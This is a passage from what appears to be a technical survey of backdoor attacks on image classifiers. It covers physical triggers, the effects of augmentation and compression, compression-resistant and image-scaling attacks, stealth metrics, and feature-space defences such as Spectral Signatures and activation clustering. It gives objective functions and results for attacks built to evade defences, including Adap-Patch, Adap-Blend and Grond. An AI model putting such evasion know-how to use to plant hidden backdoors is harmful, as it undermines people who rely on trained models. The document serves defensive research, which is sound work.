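A small number of trials leaves a lot of doubt about the success rate, even when the trials are independent. If all five photographs of a person in sunglasses activate the backdoor, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 104 successes out of 104, the limit is 97%, but only for photographs taken under similar conditions. The 104 photographs of glowing hearts came from a closed road, and Yuan and colleagues tested the recognition models on their own, not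 as part of a complete self-driving system, which might compare several frames or check a map before reacting to a sign.

The camera tests showed that real glasses, stickers, ink and umbrellas can activate a backdoor, sometimes very reliably. In every test, the researchers chose the place, the object and the moment. None of them attacked a system in ordinary use, where they could not control strangers, traffic or weather.

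### Searching a network for a wearable trigger

A defender can take advantage of the fact that a physical trigger has to be a real object. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, collect pictures of accessories that an attacker might wear and look for one that activates the backdoor. Trying every accessory at every position and size is slow, so they use a two-step search. For each possible target $t$, they first compute a rough pattern $b$ that pushes clean faces towards that person:

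$$\min_b \; \sum_x L\big(f(x+b),\,t\big) + \lambda_1 \,\text{TV}(b) + \lambda_2\,\|b\|_1$$

The second term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and favours patterns with few edges. The third keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole image. The rough pattern need not look like any object. In the second step, the defender finds the position and size at which each accessory best matches the pattern and pastes the accessory there on clean faces. The defender then ranks the accessories by how often the network classifies these faces as the target.

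Raj and colleagues trained 50 backdoored networks, each triggered by a different accessory (sunglasses, a bow tie, a fake moustache, a hat or a mask). The defender's collection contained similar accessories but not the triggers themselves. In 74% of the networks, an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five, compared with 56% for the slow search. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered the rates to 68% and 38%.

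The search found a working trigger more often than it found the one the attacker had planted. In 92% of the networks, the best accessory fooled the network on more than 80% of faces. When the planted trigger was a combination of two accessories, the search identified it in two of ten networks but found a combination that worked in eight. As with the patterns recovered by *Neural Cleanse*, a working trigger is enough to expose a backdoor, even if the defender never learns what the attacker wore.

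Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was much harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method detected 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones, which is too many for a defender to reject. Raj and colleagues suggest that it had found accidental backdoors in the clean networks. This is plausible, since a mask or a pair of sunglasses hides much of the face and may push a clean network towards predicting one particular person.

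The attacks in this test added accessories to the faces digitally, so the search has not yet been tested on a network trained on photographs of people wearing real ones. It can also find only triggers that are in the collection or resemble something in it. A defender who had collected hats and glasses would probably miss a face tattoo or a strip of white tape, both of which worked as triggers in the study by Wenger and colleagues.

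## Which triggers survive cropping, augmentation and compression

A digital trigger can change after the attacker has made it. Classifier training usually includes data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or recolours the training images to add variety. Websites compress uploaded pictures, and a defender can alter every image before the classifier receives it.

Cropping, augmentation and compression can affect whether a network learns a backdoor, if the victim applies them to the training images, and whether a learned backdoor still works, if someone applies them to the test image. Papers often merge these two questions, but the same change can make a backdoor harder to learn and more robust once learned. Random crops, for example, make a corner patch harder to learn because they sometimes cut it off, but a network that learns it anyway has seen the patch in many places and should recognise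 it when it moves.

### A patch that moves three pixels

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a test trigger must match the one used in training. They poisoned a quarter of CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner, and the attack succeeded on every test image. Moving the square by two or three pixels in the test images cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also lowered it sharply, but brightening them did not reduce it. The network seems to have learned that these pixels must be bright enough, which fits the earlier finding that a trigger can be faint in training and strong in use.

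The sensitivity to position depends on whether the trigger is added before or after cropping. Li and colleagues cropped the training images before stamping the square on them, so it was in exactly the same place in every poisoned image. A data-only attacker cannot do this, because the victim crops the images after the attacker has poisoned them.

The usual CIFAR-10 augmentation pads each image by 4 pixels on every side and takes a random 32-by-32 crop. A 3-by-3 patch in the corner stays whole in 31% of these crops and disappears in 40%. Images that lose the patch become mislabelled pictures if the attacker changed the labels, or ordinary examples of the target class if the labels were correct. This loss helps explain why Turner and colleagues had to put their pattern in all four corners. A network that learns the patch under these conditions has been trained on it in several positions, so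 the drop below 50% probably overstates how fragile an ordinary poisoned patch is.

### Flipping and shrinking the test image

A defender who does not know where the trigger is can still move it by moving everything in the image. Li and colleagues tested flipping the image left to right and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. With a 4-pixel reduction there are 25 possible positions, and only one returns a corner patch to its corner.

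The table shows attack success rates on a ResNet-34.

| Trigger | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Same square, 20% opacity | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Symmetrical pattern, correct labels | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Flipping lowers benign accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it leaves a symmetrical trigger where it was. Shrinking by 4 pixels stops all three triggers and lowers benign accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points across the two networks tested. Neither defence needs clean data or access to the network's weights.

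The second row uses a faint version of the small square, so it doesn't cover patterns blended over the whole image. A separate test covers these, using a universal perturbation as the trigger. On the ResNet-34, flipping reduced the trigger's success rate to 0.7%, and shrinking reduced it to 6.2%.

Image changes that leave the trigger in place hardly weakened the attacks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels lowered benign accuracy to 36.4% on the network with the corner square, yet the attack still succeeded every time. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation never lowered the success rate of any of the three attacks below 92%.

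### Training on transformed triggers

An attacker who expects these defences can transform the poisoned images during training. Write $A_\omega$ for a transformation with random settings $\omega$, such as whether to flip and how far to shrink. The poisoned part of the training loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(A_\omega(T(x))),\, t\big)$$

In practice, the attacker draws one setting at random each time a poisoned image appears. Li and colleagues randomly flipped the poisoned images, then shrank them by up to 4 pixels. On the ResNet-34, all three attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, whether the defender flipped the image, shrank it or did nothing.

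In these tests they also transformed the clean training images, because the network might otherwise have learned the black border left by shrinking as a second trigger. The risk is real, since Xu and colleagues built their attack on a transformation alone.

The added variety lowered the success rate of the symmetrical pattern, which was on only a quarter of the target class, from 95.6% to 86.0% on undefended VGG-19 networks. It also protects the trigger only within the range of changes used in training. When the defender shrank images by more than 4 pixels, success fell sharply.

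The shorter follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tests this training on a few triggered CIFAR-10 images that were printed and photographed from near and far. The network trained on transformed triggers gave every photograph the target label, while the ordinary backdoored network gave it to none. There were too few photographs to estimate a success rate. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) extends the approach to face recognition by simulating changes in angle, distance, rotation, brightness and noise during training.

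### How JPEG rounds a trigger away

Compression leaves a trigger where it is but can erase it. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the DCT to each block. It then divides every coefficient $D$ by a step $q$ and stores the nearest whole number. Opening the file multiplies that number by $q$ again:

$$\hat D = q \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{D}{q}\right)$$

The steps are larger at lower quality settings and for high frequencies, where people notice errors less. In the standard's example table for brightness, they range from 10 to 121 at quality 50. The usual scaling reduces them to between 2 and 24 at quality 90.

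Take a low-frequency coefficient of 50 and a step of 16. Since $50/16 = 3.1$, JPEG stores 3, and the opened file contains 48.

- A trigger that adds 2 makes the coefficient 52. $52/16 = 3.25$ also rounds to 3, so the file again contains 48 and the trigger is gone.
- A trigger that adds 20 makes it 70. $70/16 = 4.4$ rounds to 4, so the file contains 64, and a change of 16 survives.

A small change can survive compression by chance if it pushes a coefficient past a rounding point. If the step is 16 and low-frequency coefficients are spread evenly between rounding points, adding 2 pushes about one in eight of them past one, and each of those changes by 16. This is less likely at high frequencies, where natural values are mostly close to zero. With a step of 99, a change of 40 to a coefficient of zero always rounds back to zero.

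JPEG also separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at half the resolution. Even at high quality settings, this removes a colour pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next.

### Predictions and tests

By this arithmetic, faint noise should disappear, because noise of about 5 levels per pixel changes each coefficient by about 5, which is at most half a step at quality 50. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) used random noise as a trigger on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 6.6%. JPEG2000 cut it to 6.2%, and WebP cut it to 4.0%.

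A trigger's strength should matter as much as its kind of pattern. Liu and colleagues compressed images from several other attacks when they tested LADDER. DUBA's trigger changed pixels by about 9 levels, judging by its PSNR, and succeeded 8.8% of the time at quality 50. Narcissus, used with changed labels, altered pixels by about 30 levels and still succeeded 70.1% of the time. FTrojan's faint colour waves succeeded only 9.4% of the time even at quality 90, as expected when compression reduces colour resolution.

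Low-frequency signals should survive JPEG compression better because JPEG quantizes them in smaller steps. LADDER changes three coefficients per colour channel, and the reported size of its trigger on CIFAR-10 implies that each changes by roughly 7 units within an 8-by-8 block. That is more than most low-frequency steps at quality 90 but less than those at quality 50, so the trigger should survive mild compression well and strong compression in part. Its measured success rates were 89.9% at quality 90 and 79.8% at quality 50. When the same search was restricted to only middle or only high frequencies, the triggers' success rates fell below 10% at both settings.

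A high-contrast patch should survive compression easily. If a 3-by-3 square is 160 levels brighter than its surroundings and lies within one block, it raises the block's average-brightness coefficient by $9 \times 160/8 = 180$, or about 11 quantization steps of 16. Liu and colleagues found that a BadNets patch worked 92.6% of the time at quality 50, compared with 98.8% without compression. Xue and colleagues found that the word "TEST" stamped on the image worked 85.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on larger face images.

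The stamp that *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* computes from the network's neurons worked 96.6% of the time on faces but only 54.7% on CIFAR-10. The attack sets the stamp's colours pixel by pixel, and in CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images much of that detail may be in the frequencies that JPEG rounds most coarsely.

A warp should at least partly survive JPEG compression. If it moves a vertical edge between brightness 200 and 100 by half a pixel, one column of pixels changes by 50, which alters the block's eight horizontal-frequency coefficients by about 50 on average. Most of the quantization steps for those coefficients at quality 50 are smaller than that. WaNet does not report a compression test, but its triggers worked in 96% of phone photographs of a screen. BppAttack's rounding changes pixel values by at most about 8 levels, even with dithering, so JPEG should erase most of it.

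A 3-by-3 Gaussian blur cut the BadNets patch's success rate to 15.1% in the LADDER tests, although JPEG had barely affected it, because a blur mixes the patch with the surrounding pixels regardless of contrast. A Wiener filter smooths less where contrast is high, so at the same size it left the success rate at 88.1% in the LADDER paper and 96.0% in the LFBA paper by Qiao and colleagues, from the same group.

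On the BadNets network, JPEG lowered benign accuracy from 92.0% to 89.0% at quality 90 and 78.8% at quality 50, and the Gaussian blur lowered it to 66.2%. BM3D, a denoiser that compares similar parts of an image, lowered accuracy less. Qiao and colleagues found that its milder setting cut FTrojan's success to 15.8% and left that network's accuracy at 87.3%, but did nothing against the patch or their own low-frequency trigger.

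### Teaching the network the compressed trigger

Xue and colleagues also built an attack that survives compression, for an attacker who controls training. Write $J$ for compression and $\varphi$ for the output of the network's last one or two layers. For each poisoned image, training minimises

$$L\big(f(T(x)),t\big) + L\big(f(J(T(x))),t\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\varphi(T(x)) - \varphi(J(T(x)))\big\|_2$$

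The first two terms train the network to give the target label with and without compression. The third, with $\alpha = 0.1$, makes the network represent both versions the same way. On CIFAR-10, the attacker used 1,000 uncompressed poisoned images and 3,000 compressed ones covering all three formats. The table shows success rates after JPEG compression at quality 50.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, resistant | Faces, ordinary | Faces, resistant |
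|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6.6% | 98.8% | 11.5% | 81.8% |
| Word "TEST" | 85.6% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Stamp computed from the network | 54.7% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 99.7% |

Benign accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than with the ordinary attacks. Some of the resistance carried over to formats not used in training. When the attacker trained only with JPEG, the noise trigger on CIFAR-10 still worked on 67.9% of JPEG2000 images and 72.4% of WebP images.

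The comparison does not show how much the third term contributes, because the ordinary attack included no compressed images. Adding compressed copies to the poisoned data might achieve most of the gain, and a data-only attacker could do that too. The full method reached 95.0% success after JPEG compression with 600 compressed copies, or 200 per format if divided evenly.

The attacker can only train the network on the part of the trigger that survives compression. This may be why the noise trigger on face images remained the weakest case. Its success rate dropped further when the quality setting was below 50.

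### Cutting and mixing the training images

Stronger augmentation can stop some backdoors from forming. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods that combine training images. Mixup averages two pictures and their labels, so an equal mixture of a cat and a truck is labelled half cat, half truck. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one picture onto another and splits the label in proportion to the area each picture covers.

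The attack added a random 4-by-4 patch to images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept their correct labels. The table gives averages over 20 runs, each with a different pair of target and source classes.

| Training | Success, 10% of class patched | Benign accuracy | Success, whole class patched | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
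| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

Mixup fails as a defense when every image in the target class has the patch. The averaged image still contains a fainter patch, and its label still includes the target class, so the patch still perfectly predicts the target. CutMix often covers the patch or pastes a part of a target-class image that doesn't include it into another image. The network then trains on pieces of the target class without the patch and has to learn what the class looks like.

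This defence therefore does not reduce accuracy on clean images. The 9-point gain in the last column only restores accuracy lost to the attack. With 10% of the class patched, CutMix improved accuracy by 0.8 points.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The preliminary version, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), averaged only four runs and found that CutMix reduced attack success to 23% and 36% in the same two settings. In the longer paper, CutMix also reduced the success rate of the label-consistent attack from 65% to 15% and of the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%.

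All these attacks keep the labels correct. If an attacker instead labels a picture of a dog "cat", only the patch explains the label, so CutMix should be less effective. Neither paper tests this.

They also do not test a backdoor attacker who prepares for the augmentation. They test that kind of preparation only for an attack without a trigger, which makes the network misclassify one chosen image. Mixing four images at a time cut that attack's success from 90% to 5%, but an attacker who used the same augmentation while preparing the poison reached 55%. This mixing also lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%.

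### Searching 71 transformations for a defence

A defender can combine both approaches by retraining a suspect network on transformed images and then transforming its inputs. In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched 71 image transformations for the best combination. They first applied each one to test images from three attacks and discarded any that lowered benign accuracy below 70%. The table shows attack success for three of the six best, with benign accuracy in brackets.

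| Change to the test image | Small corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | Faint global pattern, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% (89.5%) | 98.5% (90.0%) | 100% (96.0%) |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 25.0% (84.0%) | 64.5% (80.5%) | 87.0% (74.0%) |
| Brightening and median filter | 28.5% (81.5%) | 68.0% (79.0%) | 82.0% (94.0%) |
| Random shrinking and padding | 62.5% (87.5%) | 65.0% (84.5%) | 94.0% (95.5%) |

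No single transformation was a sufficient defence, and the watermark survived all of them. Shrinking and padding was much less effective against the corner pattern than in Li and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because this version shrinks each image by a random amount of up to 20%, so some images hardly change. The trigger may also have moved during training in one attack but not the other. Each figure comes from only 200 images.

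In the final defence, the defender puts 10,000 clean images through all six transformations and retrains the network on them for five passes. At test time, every input goes through two median filters and the random shift, rotation and scaling. Qiu and colleagues report that this reduced the three attacks to very low success rates with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Without retraining, even all six transformations together stopped only the small corner pattern.

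The retraining also prepares the network for distorted inputs that would otherwise lower its accuracy. But it uses 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set, and a customer who bought a network may not have that many. Qiu and colleagues also exclude semantic triggers, such as a green car, which should survive any transformation that preserves the content of a photograph.

### Later attacks and tests

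Newer triggers, such as the smooth one in *DSBA* and the checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks, are designed with these defences in mind. Some defenders now use transformations to detect triggers rather than destroy them. They distort an input in several ways and check whether the network's output changes in an unusual pattern. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues warn that these checks slow the system down and raise false alarms. They add that the checks can miss triggers that are computed from each image or trained to withstand transformations.

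### When downscaling reveals the trigger

Resizing can also create a trigger that was not visible before. Networks accept images of a fixed size, so software usually shrinks a photograph first, and fast methods do not use every pixel. If the software shrinks an image from 256 to 32 pixels wide with simple bilinear scaling, each new pixel depends on at most four of the 64 pixels it replaces. An attacker can change only those few pixels so that the trigger appears when the image is shrunk.

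Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this to hide a patch. Let $S$ be the large clean image and $P$ the small image with the patch. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes $S$ shrink to $P$:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \big\|\operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta) - P\big\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

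With $\varepsilon$ set to 1 level, the network received almost exactly the same picture as in an ordinary patch attack, and the success rate did not fall. It was nearly perfect with 5% of the training data poisoned. The attacker can hide the patch in test images, training images or both. Hiding it only in training images suits a physical attack, in which a visible sticker later activates the backdoor.

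Two existing detectors scale the shrunken image back up and compare it with the original. One compares how often each brightness occurs, and the other compares where each brightness lies. Both failed to detect small patches, which change too little of the picture for either comparison. When the attacker had instead hidden a faint second picture across the whole frame, the brightness-count method caught 94.5% of images with 1% false alarms, but it caught far fewer when the attacker matched the brightness counts in advance.

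Close inspection shows unusual noise where the patch is hidden. The large test images were enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures rather than real photographs. The attacker also has to know the scaling method and the network's input size. If scaling averaged all 64 pixels, the attacker would have to change most of them, which would make the patch visible. Cropping the large image by a single pixel before scaling might also stop the attack from working, because the software would then read different pixels.

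### Trigger families compared

The success rates in the table below come from different networks and poisoning rates, so small differences between rows mean little. Blur is a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, and JPEG compression is at quality 50. "Untested" marks combinations that none of the studies discussed above measured, although other studies may have.

| Trigger | Flip | Shift, crop or shrink-and-pad | Blur | JPEG | Recapture by camera |
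|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, fixed in training | About 1% | Below 50% after 2–3 pixels | 15% | 93% | Failed in a few photographs |
| Patch, transformed in training | 100% | 100% | Untested | Untested | Worked in a few photographs |
| Symmetrical corner pattern | 96–99% | 4–5% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Universal perturbation | 1–4% | 6–12% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Narcissus, changed labels | Untested | Untested | 4% | 70% | Untested |
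| Random noise | Untested | Untested | Untested | 7–11% | Untested |
| High-frequency waves (FTrojan) | Untested | Untested | 6% | 9% | Untested |
| Low-frequency waves (LFBA, LADDER) | Untested | Untested | 95–99% | 76–80% | Untested |
| Warp (WaNet) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | 96%, from a screen |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
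| Sample-specific patterns (Input-Aware, ISSBA) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Natural features and real objects | Untested | Almost 100%, from three photographs | Untested | Untested | 81–100% for six of seven worn objects |

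## What stealth means and how it is measured

Researchers have called BppAttack stealthy because people cannot see its colour rounding, WaNet because it gets past Neural Cleanse, and LFBA because its average spectrum looks smooth. A trigger can have one of these properties but lack another.

Tajalli and colleagues start from an ideal they call latent stealthiness, the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a clean one by any means at all. Nobody can measure that, because nobody can list every possible inspection. Researchers can only measure footprints, which are differences between clean and backdoored behaviour in a particular place:

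- In input space, a stealthy trigger barely changes the image, so $T(x)$ is close to $x$.
- In feature space, the network's internal features for triggered images lie among its features for clean images and do not form a separate group.
- In parameter space, no small set of weights or feature channels carries the backdoor.

Passing a defence is weaker evidence of stealth than any of these measures. A defence combines a measurement with assumptions and a threshold, so an attack can pass because an assumption is wrong or the threshold is badly set. WaNet's networks passed *Neural Cleanse* because no small fixed pattern can reproduce a warp, so the result is not evidence that the backdoor is hidden in their features or weights. A successful defence is more informative because it proves that the attack left a trace a defender can use.

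### Two triggers with the same total error

Even in input space, how stealthy a trigger appears depends on the measure. A 3-by-3 patch that changes nine of the 1,024 pixels in one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image by 160 levels each has a total squared error of $9 \times 160^2 = 230{,}400$. Changing every pixel in the channel by 15 levels gives the same total, because $230{,}400/1{,}024 = 225 = 15^2$. In general, changing $k$ of $n$ pixels by $a$ gives the same squared error as changing all of them by $a\sqrt{k/n}$.

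| Measure | Nine-pixel patch | Faint full-image signal |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 230,400 | 230,400 |
| PSNR | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 160 | 15 |
| Sum of all changes | 1,440 | 15,360 |

PSNR does not distinguish the two triggers. The patch's largest single change is more than ten times the signal's, but the sum of its changes is less than a tenth of the signal's.

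The ranking of real attacks also depends on whether we measure the largest change or the total change. On CIFAR-100, Tajalli and colleagues found that the largest change averaged 214 levels for the BadNets patch and 5 for BppAttack, but the patch's total change was little more than half of BppAttack's.

### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark covers ten attacks, three architectures and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette). Six of the attacks are BadNets, a blended pattern, WaNet, BppAttack, DFST and Narcissus. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to hide in feature space, and Grond is designed to hide in parameter space. In the tenth, DFBA, the attacker needs no training data and edits a trained model so that one channel in each layer passes on the trigger's signal.

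The main comparison uses a ResNet-18 and covers 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues took ten measurements of the image, three of the features and three of the parameters. They ranked the results within each dataset and scaled the ranks from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1. The last three columns of the table show the averages of these ranks. The PSNR values are for test images.

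| Attack | Attacker controls | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Training | 40.5 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | Training | 31.5 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Grond | Training | 30.7 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| BadNets | Data | 25.8 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 25.3 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Blended pattern | Data | 21.0 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
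| Adap-Blend | Data | 20.9 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 18.2 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 14.9 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| DFST | Training | 14.0 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

BppAttack is the stealthiest attack in image space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space, so no attack is the stealthiest in all three. Grond is the most balanced, but its stealth in image space is still near the middle of the range.

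Tajalli and colleagues tested whether the measures agree by computing rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the attacks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Within datasets, measures from the same space agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.69 for images, 0.61 for features and 0.50 for parameters. Feature and parameter measures agreed somewhat (0.42). Image measures were almost uncorrelated with feature measures (−0.09) and slightly negatively correlated with parameter measures (−0.28).

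The figure of −0.28 suggests that attacks with fainter triggers concentrate the backdoor in fewer channels, but the evidence is weak. The 76 results come from only ten attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this, the correlation pooled over all datasets was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. The evidence is much stronger that measures agree better within a space than across spaces, with a gap of 0.50 and an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

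The ranking also compares attackers with unequal access. Grond's attacker can modify the model's weights during training, which a BadNets attacker with access only to the data cannot do.

Tajalli and colleagues used only small images, the largest being Imagenette images shrunk to 80 pixels wide. Their ten attacks do not include physical or semantic triggers, frequency-domain attacks, ISSBA, or the Input-Aware attack. They trained most combinations only once. When they retrained four attacks with different random seeds, two of the three parameter measures typically varied by about 17%.

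### Why a failed backdoor looks stealthy

A small footprint is useful only if the backdoor works, so the next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate is 5% unless the column lists a different rate, and DFBA involves no poisoning.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, 0.3% | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 99.8% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
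| WaNet | 98.5% | 95.3% (at 2%) | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 69.5% (at 2%) | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 92.2% | 28.7% | 23.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 87.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| DFST | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| DFBA | 100% | – | 100% | – |

The BadNets patch works on every network and needs only 150 poisoned images. WaNet and BppAttack, which have the highest PSNR, mostly fail on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. ViT-Small was also less accurate without a backdoor, at 80.6% against 94.7% for the ResNet-18, so a better-trained transformer might learn these triggers.

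If a network never learned the trigger, adding the trigger to an image barely changes the network's features, and no channel's activation changes much. A network with a perfectly hidden backdoor would produce the same measurements.

BppAttack on Imagenette shows that an attack can look stealthy when it Fails to work. At a 5% poisoning rate, it succeeded 73.6% of the time, and the trigger changed the output of the most affected channel in the last convolutional layer by 59.2 units. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, it succeeded 1.0% of the time and the change was 0.39, the smallest for any attack on any dataset. Judged by that change alone, BppAttack would be the stealthiest attack in the study.

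Tajalli and colleagues checked whether such failures had distorted their ranking. After they removed every result with a success rate below 80%, the same three attacks still had the smallest footprints in their respective spaces, although only one result each remained for Adap-Patch and Grond. They then retrained both attacks 14 more times. In every run, each attack had a smaller footprint than 28 networks with older backdoors, on two of the three measures for its space.

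Those 28 networks did not include Narcissus, a closer rival. On CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, Narcissus had a higher success rate than Adap-Patch and a smaller footprint on all three feature measures, though only barely on one. Adap-Patch ranks first in feature space only when ranks are averaged over datasets and poisoning rates, and that average includes several runs in which its backdoor failed.

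### Finding poisoned images by their features

Defenders have used feature-space footprints to clean training data since 2018. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that training makes poisoned images easier to find. The trigger is such a strong clue to the target class that the network learns features that amplify it. Their defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
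2. For each class, compute the features $\varphi(x_i)$ of every image at a late layer, and their average $\bar\varphi$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score $\big((\varphi(x_i)-\bar\varphi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, and retrain.

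Tran and colleagues also derive a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of either group in any direction, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average features of clean and poisoned images. Separation is guaranteed if

$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 if 1% is. The defence can work with less separation, but the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

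Some of the triggers Tran and colleagues tested were single pixels, such as a grey one on an aeroplane that could be mistaken for cloud and a brown one on a car that could be mistaken for dirt. With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the training set, the network gave about 90% of triggered images the attacker's chosen label. Their defence often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network then misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. The same method failed when they applied it to the pixels.

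Activation clustering sorts the images in each class into two groups by the activations they produce in the network. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue that a network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. It labels a real sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it detects the features of a stop sign and a sticker.

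The defender takes the outputs of the last hidden layer for all images in a class, compresses them to a few dimensions, and uses a standard algorithm, k-means, to split them into two clusters. The algorithm finds two clusters even in a clean class, so the defender needs a further test:

- A clean class usually splits about evenly, so a cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious.
- The silhouette score compares an image's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the other, $b$, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A class average above 0.10 to 0.15 suggests two real groups.
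- The defender can retrain without one cluster and classify its images. If most of them get another label, they were probably poisoned.

Activation clustering put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a separate cluster from the clean ones on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. But Guo and colleagues report that it separates the images poorly on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel, a kind of trigger that Spectral Signatures had detected. An attacker who tested only against activation clustering could have called that pixel stealthy in feature space.

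### Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who controls only the data can prevent this separation. They attribute the separation to the network learning the trigger as an overwhelming signal unrelated to the rest of the picture. To prevent it, they add the trigger to extra images that keep their correct labels. The network can then no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the content of the picture.

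Leaving correct labels on some triggered training images also weakens the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use fainter, varied triggers in training and a stronger one at test time. Adap-Blend cuts the blended pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each triggered training image at a blend ratio of 0.15. At test time it uses the whole pattern at 0.2. Half of the triggered training images keep their correct labels. Adap-Patch puts one of four half-transparent patches on each triggered training image, and two thirds of these images keep their correct labels. At test time it uses two of the patches at once, fully opaque.

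The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack, not counting images with extra triggers and correct labels. SPECTRE is a later defence that refines Spectral Signatures.

| Attack | Success without defence | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
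| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best evidence that the new attacks are stealthy is that they evaded SPECTRE, which caught nearly everything else. Their evasion of activation clustering shows almost nothing, since that defense also missed the ordinary blended pattern.

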